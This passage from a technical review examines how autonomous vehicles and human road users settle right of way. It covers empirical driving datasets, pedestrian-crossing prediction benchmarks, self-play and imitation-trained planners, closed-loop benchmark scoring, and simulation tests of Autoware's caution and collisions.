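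Li and colleagues then timed the changes. A change began when a vehicle's speed differed from the speed expected from the road layout by more than 0.3 m/s for at least 400 milliseconds. An event was concurrent if all the changes by both drivers fell within 400 milliseconds, sequential if one driver clearly changed first, and one-sided if only one driver changed.

Depending on the dataset and type of interaction, 34% to 59% of events were concurrent, 34% to 55% were sequential and at most 13% were one-sided. The table shows the events with conflicting paths, where priority is most often in question. The highway recordings in highD had no such events.

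| Dataset | Conflicting events | Concurrent | Sequential | Sequential events with a stable order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERACTION | 436 | 44% | 49% | 87% |
| inD | 121 | 46% | 50% | 85% |
| rounD | 906 | 34% | 53% | 96% |
| Waymo | 491 | 52% | 41% | 83% |
| nuPlan | 316 | 55% | 34% | 89% |

Sequential events outnumber concurrent ones in the three datasets filmed from above, while concurrent events are more common in the two recorded by cars. The two groups of datasets cover different roads, but they were also processed differently, and smoothing a track can shift when a change seems to begin.

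Across all types of interaction, 80% to 100% of sequential events kept a stable order. This gives only limited support for fixed leaders and followers, because Li and colleagues called an order stable unless it reversed at least twice. The typical event lasted only two to three and a half seconds, which leaves little time for two reversals. The 100% figure comes from just 12 following events in inD.

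They also checked whether one driver's change led to a new change by the other. Averaged over the datasets, this happened in 41% of the pairs they could assess, from 27% in the Waymo data to 48% in highD. In the remaining pairs, the second driver had already begun to change. The calculation leaves out drivers who did nothing, so 41% is not the share of drivers who respond to others. About 64% of the responses came within 400 milliseconds, which is faster than most people can see a car slow down and brake in turn. In many of these cases, both drivers were probably reacting to something earlier, such as the sight of each other approaching.

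The 0.3 m/s threshold can also make simultaneous actions look sequential. If two drivers start braking at the same instant, one at 3 m/s² and the other at 0.5 m/s², the harder braker passes the threshold after 0.1 seconds and the other after 0.6. The event then counts as sequential, with the harder braker acting first.

Li and colleagues conclude that leader-follower games and simultaneous games each describe a substantial part of real traffic, but neither describes all of it. A planner that always treats the AV as leader will often be wrong about the timing, as will one that always assumes simultaneous choices. Li and colleagues caution that timing doesn't show what drivers knew or wanted, or how they decided. For example, a driver who slows before another car merges has changed speed first, but may have been responding to a merge they saw coming. The leader-follower model of that merge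 treats making room as the follower's move.

### Courtesy in recorded driving

Schwarting and colleagues tested SVO, the angle that describes how a driver weighs another driver's reward against their own, on 92 merges recorded on US Highway 101 for NGSIM, a government project. To predict each driver's path, their baseline treated the other cars as obstacles that would stay in their lanes.

| Prediction method | Squared position error, relative to baseline |
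|---|---|
| No interaction | 1.00 |
| Game with egoistic drivers | 0.947 |
| Game with the best fixed SVO for each merge | 0.821 |
| Game with SVO estimated throughout the merge | 0.753 |

Estimating SVO as the merge unfolded cut the squared error by 25%, so the typical error in metres fell by about 13%. Treating the merge as a game between egoistic drivers accounted for only 5 of the 25 percentage points.

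Better predictions don't show that drivers have a stable social preference. In the merge that Schwarting and colleagues describe in detail, the driver in the target lane looks egoistic after two seconds, more prosocial at five seconds when dropping back, and egoistic again when closing the gap behind the merged car. People's values don't change that fast, so an angle that the software can keep adjusting may mostly record whether the driver has just slowed down. That is useful to a planner but is weak evidence of character. The same doubt applies to their finding that merging drivers were more competitive than the others (P < 0.002), because a driver whose lane is ending has to push in somewhere.

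Wang and colleagues, who define courtesy as leaving other drivers' plans alone, studied 219 encounters at three roundabouts in the INTERACTION dataset. In each, one driver was entering and another was already inside. Their software inferred weights on egoism, courtesy and confidence (a preference for making the other driver's response predictable) from the path each driver took. They then measured how much of the time each motive was dominant. The figures for entering drivers were:

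| Roundabout | Encounters | Egoism | Courtesy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, stop signs | 168 | 27% | 49% | 23% |
| US, yield signs | 25 | 31% | 31% | 38% |
| Germany, yield signs | 26 | 35% | 14% | 51% |

Wang and colleagues take the 49% as evidence that drivers are very courteous even without the right of way. But a stop sign requires drivers to stop, and the model counts anyone who doesn't disturb the other car as courteous, so the figure doesn't distinguish obeying the law from going beyond it. Drivers already inside the same roundabout had priority, and courtesy was dominant for them 43% of the time. This is better evidence, but still ambiguous. Wang and colleagues say these drivers tended to leave faster so that others could enter sooner, but a driver in a hurry would also leave faster.

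The difference in courtesy between the countries, 31% against 14%, is based on about 25 encounters at one roundabout in each country. The two US roundabouts, which had different signs, differ by just as much. The shape of a roundabout and the amount of traffic could also affect courtesy, so these results are weak evidence about national driving cultures.

The inferred weights improved predictions most for drivers deciding whether to enter. Compared with assuming egoism, they reduced the squared prediction error at a one-second horizon by 19% for entering drivers but by only 3% for drivers already inside.

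### Giving way to pedestrians

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) used roadside observers to record gestures as well as movements. One observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver. They recorded 701 interactions at six sites without traffic lights in Leeds, Athens and Munich.

| Site | Who has priority | Interactions | Vehicles that slowed for the pedestrian | Vehicles that stopped for the pedestrian |
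|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich, zebra crossing | Pedestrian | 71 | 73% | 55% |
| Leeds, intersection | Driver | 200 | 30% | 7% |
| Munich, intersection | Driver | 107 | 21% | 21% |
| Athens, intersection | Driver | 211 | 17% | 9% |
| Munich, traffic island | Driver | 87 | 11% | 10% |
| Munich, jaywalking site | Driver | 25 | 0% | 0% |

Priority has a large effect on whether drivers slow for pedestrians, but it isn't the only factor. Many drivers slowed where they didn't have to, and about a quarter didn't slow at the zebra crossing. Lee and colleagues suggest that it was sometimes unclear whether a pedestrian there meant to cross. They also cite a study in the Czech city of Olomouc in which 36% of drivers failed to yield at zebra crossings. *Vehicle yielding probability estimation model at unsignalized midblock crosswalks in Shanghai, China* cites research in which drivers yielded less often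 to small groups, and some accelerated to discourage people from crossing. A planner that only copied recorded drivers could learn these behaviors.

Very few drivers or pedestrians signalled. No driver honked, two flashed their lights, and 19 of the 475 whose hands the observers could assess made a gesture. About 6% of pedestrians gestured, while 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle. In a follow-up survey, about half the pedestrians in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. They relied more on the vehicle's speed and distance.

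Lee and colleagues dropped eye contact from their list after a pilot because observers couldn't be sure when it had happened. Of the pedestrians they surveyed, 27% said they had used it to show they meant to cross. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles* cites an earlier survey in which 84% said they tried to make eye contact, and a study in which drivers approached faster without it. Eye contact may therefore matter more than the observers could record. The observers also avoided rush hour, and all six sites were on roads with a speed limit of about 50 km/h. Lee and colleagues expect more signalling at low speeds and when two people are stuck waiting for each other, which are also the situations where an AV would most need it.

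Drone recordings can show how drivers yield to pedestrians. *Naturalistic Yielding Behavior of Drivers at an Unsignalized Intersection* (Gankhuyag and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) uses the inD recordings of a zebra crossing in Aachen, Germany, to compare 63 drivers who yielded to a pedestrian with 211 who encountered no pedestrian.

| | Yielding to a pedestrian | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which slowing began | 43 m | 40 m |
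| Speed at that point | 8.0 m/s | 8.5 m/s |
| Lowest speed | 1.3 m/s | 5.3 m/s |
| Time spent slowing | 7.2 s | 4.6 s |

Drivers who yielded and drivers who didn't began slowing at about the same distance, because the crossing is next to an intersection. For the first few metres, a pedestrian would have trouble telling a driver who is yielding from one who is only slowing for the intersection. The yielding drivers eventually slowed to about walking pace, and on average they didn't stop completely. Drivers yielded to cyclists only nine times, which is too few to say much about those cases.

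### Predicting who will cross

Researchers usually use two collections of video filmed from cars to test programs that predict whether a pedestrian will cross. JAAD has 346 clips from North America and Europe. PIE has almost ten times as many frames, all from Toronto in clear weather. In the standard test, a program receives about half a second of video and predicts whether a pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds later.

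*TrajFusionNet+* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2026) combines the pedestrian's movements, the car's speed and a map of nearby people, vehicles and pavement. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) presents a model called ADAPT. In the table, precision is the share of predicted crossings that took place, and recall is the share of actual crossings that the model predicted.

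| Model | Test set | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajFusionNet+ | PIE | 93% | 86% | 88% |
| TrajFusionNet+ | JAAD, all pedestrians | 89% | 65% | 82% |
| ADAPT | PIE | 92% | 84% | 81% |
| ADAPT | JAAD, all pedestrians | 91% | 74% | 78% |
| ADAPT | JAAD, mostly people crossing or about to | 74% | 76% | 92% |

ADAPT's accuracy on JAAD falls from 91% to 74% when the test leaves out the easy cases. The full set includes 2,100 extra pedestrians who are away from the road and don't cross, according to *TrajFusionNet* (2025), which describes an earlier version of Landry and Akhloufi's model. About 20% of the people in the full test set cross, so a program that always predicted "won't cross" would be about 80% accurate.

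ADAPT's scores on the harder set imply that about 70% of the pedestrians crossed, so always predicting "will cross" would be only four percentage points less accurate than ADAPT. The scores also imply that ADAPT wrongly predicted a crossing for about two thirds of the pedestrians who did not cross. A car that braked for every predicted crossing would make many unnecessary stops.

*Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) reports nearly the same accuracy on this set, 73%, from a general-purpose AI model that accepts video input and was not trained for the task. Unlike ADAPT, it erred mostly by missing crossings. Its precision was 96%, but its other scores imply that it missed about 31% of crossings, compared with 8% for ADAPT. This difference matters far more to a planner than a point of accuracy, because a false alarm delays the car by a few seconds, while a missed crossing can lead to an injury.

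The car's own speed is one of the most useful inputs for predicting whether a pedestrian will cross. Without it, TrajFusionNet+'s recall on the PIE dataset fell from 88% to 76%. *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang, 2025) found that adding information about speed and timing raised accuracy by up to 19.8%. But part of that gain comes from copying the human driver, who often slows down when they think someone is about to cross, and a robotaxi has no such driver. If its planner slows the car because of a prediction, and the lower speed then raises that prediction, the system is using its own guess as evidence.

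High scores on one dataset don't always carry over to another. Landry and Akhloufi trained a version of their model on PIE and JAAD together, without the car's speed because JAAD gives it only in rough categories. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.87 to 0.77 on PIE and from 0.73 to 0.65 on JAAD. Training on each dataset separately without speed gave 0.81 and 0.71, so on PIE, leaving out speed lowered the score more than joint training did.

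These tests also score what a person did, not what they wanted to do. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey, notes that PIE labels the intention to cross separately from actual crossing. Someone who wants to cross but waits for the car counts as "not crossing", even though they might have crossed if the car had slowed.

### Predicting paths when priority is contested

Trajectory benchmarks test how well a program predicts where road users will be over the next several seconds. The program usually submits several possible futures, and the score uses the one closest to what the road user did. *Efficient Virtuoso* (2025) defines the average error as the mean distance between the predicted and actual positions over eight seconds, and counts a miss if even the best forecast ends more than 2 metres from the actual position. Other benchmarks set different limits.

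Waymo's interaction benchmark requires a joint forecast for two road users, since separate forecasts can put both in the same place at the same time. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) also points out that separate forecasts produce many combinations. Six possible futures for each of two drivers make 36 combinations, and confidence scores for each driver alone don't reliably rank them.

A small average error is compatible with many misses because most driving is easy to predict. Suppose a program makes 100 forecasts. In 95 of them a car simply continues along its lane, and the error is 0.3 metres. In the other five, two drivers could each go first, and the program gets the order wrong, with an error of 8 metres. The average is

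(95 × 0.3 + 5 × 8) / 100 = 0.69 m

which looks excellent for a program that was wrong every time priority was in doubt. Reducing the easy errors to 0.2 metres would improve the average more than getting one of the five contested cases right.

Choosing the best forecast afterwards also hides whether the model gave each forecast a reasonable probability. If one forecast has the other driver yielding and another has them going first, one of the two will probably be close, and the score will be good. The planner needs reliable probabilities because it has to act before it knows which forecast is right.

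*Mode-as-Sequence* traces part of the difficulty to training. Each recording contains only one outcome, and the usual method corrects only the forecast closest to it. The program may then produce several nearly identical forecasts, all with high confidence. The paper proposes generating the forecasts in order, each based on the ones before it, so that a new forecast can add a different outcome.

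## Learned planners and their results in simulation

Researchers test planners in simulated traffic because recordings show how people settle who goes first, but not what would have happened if software had been driving one of the cars. Many of these planners learn their behaviour instead of following hand-written rules. They may copy human drivers, search among candidate plans with a learned predictor, or train against copies of themselves, and the method affects how courteously they drive.

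### Copying human drivers

Imitation learning trains a neural network to drive like the human drivers in a set of recordings. In its simplest form, training adjusts the network to make the drivers' actual steering and acceleration at each moment as probable as possible. Designers don't have to quantify courtesy, because the network learns it from the data. If the recorded drivers made room for merging cars, the network will tend to do so too. It will also copy their lapses, such as failing to slow for pedestrians at zebra crossings.

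The main weakness of learning to drive from recordings of human drivers is that small errors compound. The recordings contain only situations that human drivers got into. If the network steers slightly too far left, it reaches a position that is rare in its data, so its next action is less reliable and may take it further off course. For example, a network might make ten decisions a second and get 1% of them wrong in familiar situations. Over nine seconds, it would make about one mistake on average if it always recovered at once, but about 31 wrong decisions out of 90 if every decision after the first mistake was also wrong.

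More data helps because it covers more situations. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested SMART, an imitation planner with some extra training in simulation, among road users that replayed recorded human trips. SMART caused a collision in 12.5% of scenes when it learned from 30 minutes of human driving, 3.3% with 30 hours, and 1.6% with 52 days.

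### Scoring candidate plans

A planner can also generate several candidate plans, use a conditional predictor to forecast how others would respond to each, and pick the plan with the best score. GameFormer (Huang, Liu and Lv, 2023), a neural network, forecasts in rounds that resemble level-k reasoning. In each round it revises everyone's path, including the AV's, based on the previous round's paths. DTPP, a planner from Huang and colleagues (2024), arranges the candidates as a tree, so the AV can slow down now and decide later whether to stop. Trees grow quickly, since five manoeuvres at each of three stages make 125 branches.

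The scoring rule for a learned planner can include courtesy. Suppose an AV approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and slowing early would delay it by 4 seconds. If it holds its speed, there is a 30% chance that the pedestrian steps out and the AV has to brake hard, which the rule scores as a loss of 10 seconds. The average loss from holding speed is therefore 3 seconds, so the AV holds its speed if the rule includes only its own losses. If holding speed also makes pedestrians wait 4 seconds on average, and the rule adds half of that wait, the loss rises to 5 seconds and the AV slows down.

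Engineers can inspect and change such a rule more easily than behavior learned across a neural network's weights. But DTPP learns its scoring from human driving data, so some of its courteous behavior also comes from that data.

### Practising against copies

In self-play, a planner learns by trial and error in traffic where copies of itself control the other road users, so the traffic improves as the planner does. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a planner this way in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, over 1.6 billion simulated kilometres and without recordings of human driving. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 worlds at once with up to 150 road users in each, and a single neural network controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. Training took under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

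Training rewards the network for reaching its destination and staying centred in its lane, and penalises it for collisions, running red lights or stop signs, and abrupt movements. Each simulated road user gets its own random weights for these rewards and penalties, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the road user it controls but not those of the others, so it has to handle neighbours that may be careful or reckless. After training, engineers can choose a driving style by setting the weights.

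None of these terms rewards saving somebody else time. A simulated driver gives way to avoid the penalty for a collision. Suppose that penalty is 100 points and pushing in gains 3. Pushing in then raises the driver's expected score if the other driver brakes more than 97% of the time. Most of the other drivers are copies with the same penalty, so they will usually brake. Engineers could add a courtesy term to the reward, but choosing its weight and baseline involves the difficulties described earlier.

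In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained planners by self-play on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to run a real car. Their networks were about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and scored well below them on benchmarks. The reward had no term for yielding at crosswalks or stop lines, and the paper shows what a planner can miss without such terms.

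When a pedestrian was waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of 64 test scenes. When the pedestrian walked across on a fixed path, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind the pedestrian in 71% and passed in front in 15%. The car gave way much more often to pedestrians who were already crossing than to those who were waiting.

In another 63 scenes, one car approached on a main road and another on a side road with a stop line. They never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. When Sisask and colleagues hid the stop lines, the order in which the cars went changed in only one scene. The copies had learned to settle who goes first almost without regard to right of way. The car also learned to avoid the penalty for running red lights. The penalty applied only to the stop line in the car's own lane, so it sometimes drove around the line through the oncoming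 lane.

Some habits of learned planners work among copies of the same planner but can fail with other drivers. In one benchmark, a car run by a learned planner would pull out to pass another vehicle and meet an oncoming car run by different software. Both cars braked and neither made room, so they remained stuck.

### Adding a little human driving

Self-play can produce conventions that Cornelisse and colleagues call "alien". In merging, for example, either driver going first can be an equilibrium. Copies of one network need to coordinate only with each other, and nothing in the reward makes their conventions match people's.

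To address this, they first train a small imitation network. During self-play, the planner loses points if its action probabilities differ from that network's. The rest of the reward is 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. The table shows how the planners did among replayed human traffic.

| Training | Human driving used | Scenes with any collision | Collisions the planner caused | Left the road |
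|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Self-play | None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Self-play plus human data | 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Self-play plus human data | 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Self-play plus human data | 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Adding half an hour of human driving data to self-play training cut the collisions the planner caused by about two thirds, though the planner left the road more often. In one example, the planner trained only by self-play drove through narrow gaps, while the one trained with human data waited for others to pass, so the courtesy again came from the data. The other road users were replayed from recordings and couldn't respond, so the test shows that the planner fitted in with what people had done, but not that people would cooperate with it.

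*SPACeR* (2025) takes a similar approach but uses a much larger model of human driving as the guide. It's unclear how much self-play contributes. *DriveZero* (2026) compared training a single car with training it alongside up to ten copies. Self-play had no consistent advantage across six closed-loop evaluations, even though the self-play runs got twice as many training updates.

### What companies have published

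Robotaxi companies publish more about their research than about the planners in their cars. Waymo has released driving data and the Waymax simulator, and its researchers co-wrote *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), which combined imitation with reinforcement learning. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention this combination as a way to extend their own results. Research papers don't show which method a robotaxi uses today, or how much weight its planner gives to other people's delay.

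Companies outside the robotaxi business are also interested in self-play. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues did their work at Apple, which runs no robotaxi service. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the driverless-truck developer PlusAI says it uses self-play to prepare for rare combinations of events, such as a driver who hesitates on an on-ramp and then darts out. This is the company's description of its own product, so it is not evidence of how well the method works.

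### How closed-loop tests score a drive

In a closed-loop simulation, the planner's choices change what happens next. The test usually starts from a recorded scene, then the planner drives one car while the simulator moves the others. nuPlan, a widely used benchmark, draws on 1,282 hours of driving in four cities. Scenes in nuPlan and Waymax last between 8 and 14 seconds and cover less than 100 metres.

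Most of these tests move the other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead:

dv/dt = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead and s\* the desired gap. The maximum acceleration is a, and δ is usually 4. Suppose a simulated car is travelling at 8 m/s and its desired speed is 12 m/s, with a at 1.5 m/s² and s\* at 10 metres. With a 20-metre gap, it accelerates at 0.8 m/s², but if an AV cuts in and reduces the gap to 5 metres, it brakes at 4.8 m/s².

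A car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) won't make room for a merging AV in advance, but it will always brake once the AV is in front. An assertive planner can rely on this, and the hard braking doesn't lower the AV's comfort score because it happens in the other car.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, introduced a newer test called BehaviorBench. It gives each drive this score:

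Score = (no at-fault collision) × (stayed on the road) × (reached the goal) × (0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × lane alignment + 0.3 × lane centring)

Each of the first three terms is either 0 or 1, and a drive that fails any of them scores 0. A drive that passes all three with a comfort score of 0.5, perfect alignment and a centring score of 0.8 gets 0.84. An AV that lets others go first and doesn't reach its goal before the scene ends scores 0, the same as one that causes a crash. If it does arrive in time, the delay it spared other people doesn't raise its score.

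Benchmarks also use different standards for good driving. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that tests with the CARLA simulator penalise running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting a vehicle. In nuPlan there is no penalty for running a red light, and doing so can even raise the score, because the score rewards progress and penalises hard braking.

### Rule-based and learned planners

In 2023, a simple rule-based planner called PDM beat learned planners to win the nuPlan competition. It assumes that everyone else will keep their current speed and direction for four seconds. It then tries 15 versions of the IDM formula with different target speeds, scores each for traffic rules, progress and comfort, and follows the best. It can't change lanes. Its win suggests that the test required little interaction with other drivers.

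By 2025 a learned planner had overtaken PDM. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reported that their self-play planner beat the previous best results on nuPlan, Waymax and CARLA without training on any of them. Distelzweig and colleagues then compared PDM with their own self-play planner, which used a much simpler reward. They also combined the two, with the self-play planner taking over when PDM found no acceptable plan. All scores in the table are out of 100. interPlan is a small set of harder scenes built on nuPlan. The last two columns show BehaviorBench scores against IDM traffic, on 1,000 random scenes and 1,000 chosen for heavy interaction.

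| Planner | nuPlan | interPlan | Random scenes | Interactive scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM (rules) | 92.1 | 41.7 | 63.9 | 24.1 |
| DiffusionPlanner (imitation) | 82.8 | 25.8 | – | – |
| SMART (imitation) | – | – | 48.1 | 28.1 |
| Self-play | 67.2 | 42.1 | 58.1 | 45.1 |
| PDM plus self-play | 92.5 | 43.2 | 69.1 | 57.1 |

In this comparison, older rule-based methods still beat the learned planners in routine driving. In scenes that require negotiation, self-play does far better than the rules, and combining the two does better still. But even the combination scores only 57 out of 100, which is poor for a planner that would share the road with people.

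The self-play planner's bolder driving lowered its comfort and safety scores on nuPlan. It scored 39 for comfort and 63 for keeping a safe time to collision, compared with PDM's 95 and 94, and made only slightly more progress (92 against 90). The bolder driving helped more on interPlan, where the self-play planner scored 70 for progress and PDM scored 45.

Distelzweig and colleagues also varied the traffic. They trained a separate network with random reward weights, as in Gigaflow, and set the weights to produce aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. These are the scores on the interactive scenes:

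| Other drivers | PDM | Self-play | PDM plus self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained like the self-play planner | 29.2 | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| Aggressive | 20.8 | 46.5 | 53.2 |
| Normal | 14.0 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
| Cautious | 8.4 | 40.1 | 39.1 |
| Replayed recordings | 20.7 | 37.1 | 52.4 |

The self-play planner performed best when the other drivers were trained the same way, and it almost never caused a collision with them. It caused collisions at least ten times as often in IDM traffic, and more training didn't close the gap. Gigaflow's varied rewards are meant to prevent this kind of overfitting, and Distelzweig and colleagues consider the approach effective but resource-intensive to train and tune.

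All three planners scored lower among cautious drivers than among aggressive ones. A driver who keeps slowing down can block the AV, and PDM has no way to go around. Slow traffic also makes it harder to reach the goal in time. The result resembles the earlier merge in which two very generous drivers each waited for the other, and it is a reason to test courteous planners among drivers who are also courteous.

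### Simulated pedestrians who don't react

The cars in these tests usually respond to the AV in some way, but the pedestrians often don't. *SHRED* (2026) is an exception, training cars, cyclists and pedestrians together and giving each type its own way of moving. It notes that Gigaflow's pedestrians use the same steering model as its cars.

| Simulation | What the pedestrians do |
|---|---|
| nuPlan | Don't react to the AV |
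| BehaviorBench | Replay their recorded paths |
| Human-replay test by Cornelisse and colleagues | Replay their recorded paths |
| Training in Tartu | Follow preset paths |
| Gigaflow training | React, but steer like cars |
| SHRED training | React and move like pedestrians |

The Gigaflow planner had 15 collisions in 1,118 nuPlan scenes. In four of the collisions, a pedestrian walked into the AV while it was stopped or trying to get out of the way.

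It also distorts comparisons between assertive and courteous planners. In the earlier invented example of 100 recorded crosswalk encounters, 60 pedestrians crossed, and the car slowing down raised the chance of crossing from 30% to 90%.

| Planner | With replayed pedestrians | With pedestrians who react |
|---|---|---|
| Always slows | 40 of 100 don't cross | 10 of 100 don't cross |
| Always holds its speed | 60 of 100 step out | 30 of 100 step out |

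Replaying recorded pedestrian movements makes the courteous planner appear to stop unnecessarily four times as often as it otherwise would, and doubles the number of people who step out in front of the assertive one. It favours whichever planner behaves most like the recorded driver. Simulated pedestrians who always get out of the way would cause a different error, making an AV that never yields look both safe and quick. Simulated pedestrians therefore need to react about as often, and as late, as people do.

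### A human-like pedestrian in front of Autoware

In *Realistic adversarial scenario generation via human-like pedestrian model*, Wang, Dogar and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of pedestrian matters. They set up a zebra crossing in CARLA with one car and one pedestrian. The car approached at 30 km/h, and the pedestrian appeared two metres from the kerb when the car was 6, 10, 14 or 18 seconds away. Either Autoware, an open-source driving system, or CARLA's much simpler built-in controller drove the car.

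The study compared two simulated pedestrians. CARLA's standard pedestrian walks to a destination and avoids nearby objects, but doesn't predict what the car will do or decide whether a gap is safe. The human-like pedestrian, from the COMMOTIONS model, has limits on perception and movement, makes somewhat random decisions, and has settings that vary to represent different people. Each combination of car and pedestrian had 80 runs, 20 at each of the four arrival times.

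The human-like pedestrian had no collisions with either car, while the standard pedestrian had several, mostly when it appeared 10 or 14 seconds before the car would arrive. The human-like pedestrian crossed before the car in about 10% of runs at 6 seconds and nearly 100% at 18 seconds, as expected of someone who judges gaps. The standard pedestrian showed no clear pattern, and often crossed before the CARLA-controlled car even at 6 seconds.

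Wang and colleagues counted any deceleration above 2.5 m/s² as hard braking. CARLA's controller braked hard in more than 80% of runs with the standard pedestrian at an arrival time of 6 seconds. With the human-like pedestrian, the rate stayed below 20% at every arrival time, and Autoware almost never braked hard for that pedestrian.

The same driving software can therefore look dangerous or safe depending on who is crossing. The 80 runs without a collision don't show that Autoware is safe at zebra crossings. A collision rate of almost 4% could have produced that result even if the runs had been independent, and they weren't, because each simulated person was used in four of them.

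The researchers then tuned CARLA's controller, which they chose over Autoware because it could run large batches of simulations. They created 100 simulated people and searched for the arrival time that gave each one the smallest post-encroachment time (PET). Eight of the 100 had a PET below 1.5 seconds.

Wang and colleagues tuned only the distance at which the car began an emergency stop. They looked for the distance that delayed the car least while keeping PET at 1.5 seconds or more and avoiding hard braking. They tuned it separately on the eight risky encounters, on eight random ones, and on a "jaywalker" model that may dash out, freeze in the road or turn back. They then tested each setting on all 100 simulated people.

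| Controller | Average PET | Lowest PET | Runs with hard braking | Average time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 2.48 s | 1.05 s | 83% | 0.12 s |
| Tuned on risky human-like encounters | 4.96 s | 1.80 s | 17% | 0.05 s |
| Tuned on random human-like encounters | 5.32 s | 1.23 s | 11% | 0.04 s |
| Tuned on the jaywalker | 5.52 s | 1.62 s | 38% | 0.25 s |

Tuning on the risky encounters eliminated all post-encroachment times below 1.5 seconds and most of the hard braking. Tuning on random encounters gave a slightly smoother ride but left some close calls. Tuning on the jaywalker made the car too cautious, and it lost five times as much time as it did after tuning on the risky encounters.

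The time differences are only fractions of a second, and the test included the eight people whose encounters had guided the tuning. The original controller was also easy to improve because it did not actively yield. Still, the comparison with the jaywalker shows that training against people who behave absurdly can produce a car that slows down for everyone else.

### Excess caution and danger in one system

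In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (October 2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues gave Autoware something closer to a driving test. They tested 14 skills, such as following a car and turning left across traffic, by running 783 simulated cases three times each. They left out cases that were trivially easy or physically impossible. To pass a skill, Autoware had to avoid a collision in every run, and it passed 6 of the 14.

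The skills the planner passed included responding to a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but it failed others, such as responding to a pedestrian who walks along the roadside and suddenly crosses where there is no crosswalk. The car was travelling at 5 m/s (18 km/h) in both tests.

| | At a crosswalk | No crosswalk |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 150 | 99 |
| Runs with a collision | 0 | 78 (79%) |
| Delay before braking, where recorded | 0.6–1.5 s | 1.0–3.1 s |
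| Runs rated overcautious after the pedestrian had passed | 71% | 6% |

At the crosswalk, the car usually stayed back for several seconds after the pedestrian had left its path, which would also delay any driver behind it. The 71% figure combines PET with the pedestrian's distance to the side when the car moved through. Liu and colleagues rated 93% of runs as overcautious by PET alone, meaning that the car waited at least two seconds. In 37 runs, the test ended before the car entered the crossing area, so its full wait is unknown. It waited at least two seconds in 103 of the other 113 runs.

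Away from the crosswalk, a car running the same software hit the pedestrian in most runs. In 15 of the 21 runs without a collision, the car passed before the pedestrian reached its path. It gave way in the other six, all of which began with the pedestrian about 25 metres ahead.

Most of the collisions were physically avoidable. A car at 5 m/s that starts to brake after 1.5 seconds and slows at 3 m/s² stops in under 12 metres, and some of the collisions began with almost 24 metres to spare. Even in the cases rated low-risk, the car hit the pedestrian in 21 of 27 runs. Perception errors don't explain the collisions either, because the researchers bypassed Autoware's sensors and gave it the exact position of everyone nearby. The software still braked too late and often too gently. It may treat a crosswalk as a place where people are likely to enter the road, and elsewhere respond only once someone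 is in its path.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with other vehicles. When Autoware had the right of way at a roundabout, it didn't slow for an aggressive driver until that driver was already in its lane, which led to several crashes. Yet it stopped at a green light for a car facing a red one, because its predictor didn't account for traffic lights. When following another car at a steady speed, it typically stayed more than eight seconds behind. When an oncoming car drifted into its lane, it never steered away, and 71% of those runs ended in a collision.

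A planner can therefore be both too cautious and too dangerous. Making Autoware bolder based on the crosswalk runs alone, or more cautious everywhere based on the other pedestrian runs alone, would not address its late reaction. An average caution score would also be misleading, since long waits at crosswalks could cancel out collisions elsewhere. The zebra crossing that Wang and colleagues used would not have revealed the problem.

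Liu and colleagues deliberately chose more of the riskier cases, so the 79% isn't an estimate of what happens on real roads. In a separate simulation of whole trips, weighted to estimate crash rates in ordinary traffic, Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match a commercial system such as Waymo's. On a real test track, a Tesla running Full Self-Driving passed all ten cases they tried, including five in which a child-sized dummy crossed away from a crosswalk. Ten cases are too few to say how safe the Tesla is, but they show that the failure isn't common to all driving software.

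### When the people are models

A simulator can match real traffic and still be wrong about how people respond to an AV. In the simulator that Liu and colleagues used for whole trips, simulated human drivers have 2.93 crashes per million miles, close to the 3.00 recorded in Michigan. That is a good check on how the simulated drivers deal with one another, but it provides little evidence that they would respond realistically to a driverless car waiting six seconds at an empty crosswalk. Some real drivers would honk or swing around it, but a simulated driver can do so only if the model includes that response.

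People also learn how an AV behaves, as they did with the automated minibuses in La Rochelle and Trikala. In the tests described here, pedestrians have no memory of the AV from earlier scenes. A courteous planner could therefore do well in these tests but get stuck in a real neighbourhood once people learned that it would yield. An assertive planner might do better than its score if people learned to expect its behaviour, or worse if they complained until the city restricted it.

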